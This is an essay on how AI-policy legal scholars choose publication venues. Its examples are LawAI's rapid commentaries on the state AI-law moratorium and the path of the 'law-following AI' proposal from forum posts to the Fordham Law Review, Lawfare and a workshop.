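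The moratorium also faced opposition from legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy. With that many opponents, it might well have failed even if LawAI had published nothing. The commentaries supplied arguments at the right time, but there is no good way to tell whether they changed any votes.

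### Did the House version clearly violate the Byrd Rule?

Fast legal analysis can be overconfident, and one article from this debate is a good test. *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* (Weil, 2025) appeared in Lawfare on 30 May 2025. LawAI, where Weil is a non-resident senior fellow, reposted it on its website. The parliamentarian cleared the moratorium three weeks after the article appeared, but this does not necessarily prove him wrong, because he was writing about the original House text.

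But his argument was about the House version. Under the Byrd Rule, a provision's effect on federal spending or revenue can't be merely incidental to its other purposes. A provision with no such effect is still allowed if it is a necessary term or condition of a provision that has one. The House bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million to update its computer systems, and Weil thought it absurd to call a ban on state AI regulation a necessary condition of that. He pointed out that in 2021 the parliamentarian had advised against including a minimum wage increase and legal status for some immigrants, both of which had more direct effects on the budget.

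The parliamentarian's ruling doesn't refute Weil's claim, because she cleared a different provision, in which states agreed to the pause in return for money. The Senate's rewrite is some evidence in his favour, because a committee aide said the Byrd Rule had prompted it, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. Lawyers at Covington also wrote on the firm's blog, Inside Global Tech, that the House version would likely have failed. Weil is probably right that the House version broke the rule, but the reported rulings concerned only the Senate text, so his claim that it "clearly" did is untested.

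His forecast of what Republicans would do next was weaker. He set out three ways they might get the provision through the Senate. They could hope that no senator objected, pressure or replace the parliamentarian, or overrule her. He did not include rewriting the provision as a condition on grants to states, which they did within a few weeks, even though his own explanation of the rule had described the exception that made this possible.

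### Errors and safeguards

The moratorium commentaries have some smaller problems that come with fast work. The broadband analysis says the Airline Deregulation Act overrode "state AI laws", and the later memo repeats the error. The act dates from 1978 and concerns airlines' prices, routes and services. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, but a law review's student editors would probably have caught it.

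More importantly, the memo was partly out of date when LawAI published it. It says that the parliamentarian "has not ruled on either" of the two problems, which seemed right on 26 June. She had reopened her review that week because it was unclear which broadband money the condition covered, according to Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025). On 27 June she ruled on the first problem, advising that the provision complied only if the condition applied to just the new $500 million, according to a Senate Democratic announcement reported in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

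Cruz declared the issue settled, but he and Cantwell were still arguing on 30 June about how much money the bill put at risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). LawAI's analysis of the text remained useful, but the memo would have misled anyone who relied on it for the state of the proceedings, even with the note at the top confirming that the analysis was current.

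A time stamp is most useful when it identifies the version of the bill, as LawAI's 2:50 pm note did. Updates should also say what changed, because someone who had already forwarded the first version to a senator's office would want to know. The 10:28 pm stamp on the Blackburn analysis shows that it was revised within 33 minutes, but not whether the revision corrected a typo or a legal conclusion. Another approach is to keep one page current throughout the debate. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) did this with a list of questions and answers that carried the date of its last update.

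Authors can also limit what they claim. After a draft executive order on state AI laws leaked in November 2025, *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025) covered what Bullock saw as some of the most important legal issues and stated that its analysis was not comprehensive. The moratorium commentaries were less consistent. The first said that the power to take back money "clearly and unambiguously" covered all $42.45 billion, while the memo called this the most likely reading but "not 100% certain". The Heritage writers quoted the stronger version, and authors should expect other readers to do the same.

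Internal review can be quick too. A colleague who didn't work on the draft can compare every quotation with the latest bill text, then check each statement about the proceedings against that day's news. The second check would probably have caught the outdated sentence in the memo. A disputed interpretation is harder to catch, especially if everyone at the institute reads the law the same way.

Public replies help with that, though they come after publication. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* challenged Bullock's 2026 article on the Great American AI Act, arguing that the override of state laws he called "sweeping" was extremely narrow. LawAI also returned to the moratorium's wording after the vote. In December 2025, *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (Bullock, 2025) examined the phrase that preemption proposals often use to define which state laws survive, and found "very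 little agreement among experts" about what it means.

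## Publishing one project in several venues

Authors can publish the same project in more than one of these venues. Cullen O'Keefe of LawAI, for example, has presented the idea of "law-following AI" (AI agents that refuse to act illegally, even when their users tell them to) in forum posts, a preprint, a short Lawfare article, podcasts, a law review article and a workshop report. These came out over four years and were aimed at different audiences.

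### From forum posts to a law review

O'Keefe first set out the idea on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss their work, while working at OpenAI. *Law-Following AI 1* (O'Keefe, 2022) sketched an agent that would refer legally doubtful actions to a human or automated adviser, and invited anyone seeking funding to work on the idea to contact him. One reader objected that such an AI would end up building warp drives in strict compliance with modern building codes. O'Keefe replied that he meant only a defined set of rules and should have been clearer, as he had accidentally cut a clarification from an earlier draft.

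By 2025 O'Keefe had three co-authors: Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, and Janna Tay and Christoph Winter of LawAI. In the introduction to *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), they wrote that they did not necessarily want agents to obey every law, and they listed the choice of laws among the open questions at the end. The 2022 post had proposed that an agent estimate how a fair tribunal would rule on an action. The 2025 paper pointed out that many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court, so an AI agent working for the government may have no ruling to predict. AI researchers on a forum would have been less likely to notice this problem.

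The SSRN preprint is dated 2 May 2025. When O'Keefe announced it in his newsletter on 13 May, the Fordham Law Review had already accepted the article for its autumn volume. Readers could therefore get the article about five months before print and know which journal would publish it. The authors probably got most of their comments through other channels, since their first footnote thanks 19 people by name for comments and discussions, as well as a group at Georgetown University.

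*Law-Following AI* changed after the preprint. The version on LawAI's website says that agents "should be permitted to run some amount of legal risk", but the printed version is only "open to the possibility". Quoting the earlier version would therefore overstate the paper's final position.

### Lawfare and the workshop

On 14 May, the day after the newsletter announcement, Lawfare published *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a summary by two of the four authors that is much shorter than the law review article's 70-plus pages. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan concentrated on AI agents that work for the government and wrote that they had no strong opinions on how to regulate private ones. They used examples that a congressional aide would recognise, such as tax agents that pick the president's opponents for audits without leaving a record of any decision that could be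 challenged. They also proposed that Congress fund agencies' purchase and use of AI agents only if the agents are proven, under a specified test, to follow the law.

Lawfare released a podcast the same morning, *Cullen O'Keefe on the Impending Wave of AI Agents* (Frazier, DiResta and colleagues, 2025). O'Keefe also discussed the article on the podcast of a research organisation, in Forethought's *Should AI Agents Obey Human Laws?*

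LawAI then brought more than forty scholars to the University of Cambridge from 6 to 8 August to look for weaknesses in the proposal and plan further research. In September, an outside critique, *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado 2025), evaluated the proposal's legal foundations and technical feasibility. Fordham Law Review published the article in October. In January 2026, O'Keefe and a larger group presented a broader version of the idea to technical readers in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*.

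The workshop report took much longer than the summary, although both appeared in Lawfare. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) came out on 8 May 2026, nine months after the workshop. Lawfare can quickly publish a short article that two people have ready, but the report has 32 authors, and much of the time probably went on collecting and checking their contributions.

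The proceedings included criticism that the summary had no room for. Some participants thought existing liability rules could be adapted to keep private companies careful. Others doubted it, because insurers would pay many of the claims, and insurance doesn't seem to have improved practices in the comparable field of cybersecurity. Few disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human government employees. This supports O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's decision to focus on government in the version for policymakers.

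### What had aged by the time of print

The Fordham article's footnotes show what can go out of date while a journal edits an article. To show how fast AI was improving, the article compared two results on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems. The best model in the original study solved 1.9% of them. On 18 March 2025, the leading system solved 64.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a version from which human reviewers had removed many faulty problems. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement because the two versions differ. By the October issue, Anthropic's newest model had already scored 77.2%, according to InfoQ's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Tops SWE-Bench Verified* (2025).

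The benchmark then lost credibility. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4% of them, and evidence that every leading model it tested had seen some of the problems or their solutions in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*.

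The legal argument doesn't depend on the score. The paper uses the score to support its claim that AI companies might build expert-level agents sooner than many outsiders expect. AI systems have kept improving since. The proposal concerns agents that can do anything a person can do at a computer, which the paper said did not yet exist. If such agents were another twenty years away, legislators would have longer to prepare, but the reasons for designing the agents to obey the law would be the same.

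The argument depends on whether AI can work out what the law requires, and the evidence for that was mixed. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, but models recalled the rules themselves correctly only 59.2% of the time. O'Keefe and colleagues relied partly on the rate of improvement, which was sensible for an article that still faced months of editing. The proceedings report that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, and that OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams.

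One of the article's legal sources was out of date by publication. The article cited a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies would consider a model's tendency towards "lawlessness", and described the code as still under development. The final code had come out in July 2025, three months before the article, so readers would have had to check for themselves whether it kept that passage. Winter had served as a legal adviser on the code, and someone checked at least one other web source on 1 August, so there was time for late updates. Authors could give the student editors a list of the facts most likely to change and ask to recheck those last.

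Relative dates can also confuse readers by the time a paper is published. The authors called a July 2024 paper on the shortcomings of AI agents "somewhat outdated", which at least warned readers. But they also wrote that the first working agents had appeared "in the past few months", meaning October 2024 and January 2025. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues wrote in the proceedings that o3 had received its grades "this spring", which in a report published in May 2026 almost certainly meant the spring of 2025. Giving the month and year would have avoided the problem in both cases.

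### Other combinations

Most projects use fewer venues. Rozenshtein, Sharma and their co-author put "Unbundling AI Openness" on LawAI's website in 2025, and the Wisconsin Law Review published it in 2026. Salib and Goldstein released "AI Rights for Human Safety" as a preprint before it appeared in the Virginia Law Review. Both articles reached other scholars early and still earned a placement. O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier added a Lawfare article and a podcast to their paper on using AI to automate regulatory compliance, according to Lawfare's *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?*

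Some work doesn't need a law review. Rozenshtein has published a lecture in Lawfare, and the research agenda by Arbel and colleagues appeared there seven months after the workshop that produced it. Law review editors would have wanted a thesis instead of a list of questions, and the invitation to other scholars would have gone out later. The group also planned to update the list, and a printed article is hard to update.

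Professors may get a little academic recognition for such work. The University of Alabama's law repository lists the Lawfare *Proceedings* (Arbel and O'Keefe, 2026) among its faculty's articles. That is much less recognition than a hiring committee counting it as a placement.

The *Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* comes out in chapters, so a lawyer with a question about one provision can use the relevant chapter while contributors are still writing others.

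### Advantages that other authors may lack

People connected with LawAI also help run Lawfare. Rozenshtein is a LawAI affiliate and Lawfare's research director. Frazier, now a senior editor at Lawfare, is thanked in the Fordham article, co-hosted the podcast about it and co-wrote the proceedings. On Lawfare's podcast, Rozenshtein interviewed Frazier and O'Keefe about their compliance paper.

An article and a podcast are easier to arrange for the same morning when editors already know the work, though these ties aren't evidence that Lawfare lowered its standards. An author without such contacts should allow more time and not count on getting both.

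The four authors also had different career needs. O'Keefe and Tay work for an institute and don't need tenure, while Ramakrishnan and Winter hold university posts, where a law review article counts for more. LawAI could also organise a three-day workshop, with support from a Cambridge research centre and a British government research agency. A junior professor working alone might manage a preprint, a law review article and one short summary, which are probably the parts most worth copying.

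### A procedure for choosing

An author can choose venues by answering five questions, preferably before writing a full draft because the answers affect its length.

1. When will someone decide the question? A vote next week leaves time only for an institute's website or a memo sent directly to staff. With a few weeks, Lawfare or Just Security becomes possible. A law review makes sense if the question will still be open in a year.
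2. Who has to read the answer? "Policymakers" is too vague. An aide redrafting a definition, a judge and a company's compliance lawyer look for legal analysis in different places.
3. How much argument does that reader need? An aide may need only the faulty clause, the reason it fails and replacement wording. Scholars will expect answers to the main objections before they accept a new theory.
4. What does each author's career require? Co-authors may need different things, so they should settle this before one of them gives the best material to a venue that earns another no credit.
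5. Which exclusivity rules apply? The main ones are exclusive submission at peer-reviewed journals and Lawfare's 90-day rule. An SSRN preprint seldom gets in the way of a law review.

The answers to the first and fourth questions often conflict. The usual solution is to write two texts, as O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan did. Their Lawfare article was a new piece on a narrower subject than their preprint. If there is a deadline, the short version has to come first. Otherwise, it is safer to get the law review's acceptance before publishing the short version, because student editors look for originality and may no longer consider the idea new if a summary has been widely read.

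### Three cases

Suppose a Senate committee will vote in ten days on a bill that requires federal agencies to use only law-following AI agents, and the bill's definition of "AI agent" covers ordinary chatbots. An institute should post a two- or three-page memo on its own site within a day or two, naming the version of the bill and suggesting a better definition, as LawAI did with the broadband money in its moratorium commentaries. It should also send the memo directly to the few aides who can change the text. Ten days may also be enough for a Lawfare article, if its editors don't mind that the memo is already online.

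A professor without an institute can email the memo to the committee's staff and put it on a personal site. The memo will do little for the professor's career, but it takes only a day or two to write, and much less if the professor has already published a long article on the subject. *Law-Following AI*, for example, warns in its research agenda that a broad definition could cover too many existing systems. Someone who had already done that longer work on the general problem could answer an aide's question about this bill in an afternoon.

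A new theory of liability needs a full-length law review article. One proposal discussed at the Cambridge workshop would judge both an AI system and its developer, and would lower the developer's standard of care the more reasonably the system had behaved. No vote on it is imminent, and courts would have to adopt it case by case, so it can wait for a law review's slower schedule. The article would need to explain how to judge whether a machine behaved reasonably, whether the human standard is too low for it, and what happens if insurers pay most of the claims. A professor seeking tenure also needs the law review placement.

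The author should circulate a draft privately in the autumn, present it at a workshop if possible, and submit it around 1 February. If a journal accepts it that spring, the author can post the preprint and offer Lawfare a short article applying the paper's theory to one recent accident or lawsuit. The preprint can reach people who shape the law before the article is printed. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and professors, has a project on civil liability for AI, and its ALI Adviser site has featured *Law-Following AI*.

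An interpretation of the EU AI Act needs a different plan. One example is the question of when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties under the Act. The European Commission, companies' lawyers and eventually the EU's courts will need the answer, and most of them will look it up by the provision's number. A chapter in a commentary suits them better than an American law review article, where the same analysis might come after forty pages of background. If the Commission is consulting on guidelines, the author should also send in a short response before the deadline and post it online.

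An author who wants a European academic post may do better to write a separate article for a peer-reviewed journal, with its own argument about how the rule should work. Someone will also need to keep the commentary chapter up to date. If the Commission changes its guidelines and nobody revises the chapter, a company's lawyer could follow advice that is no longer correct.
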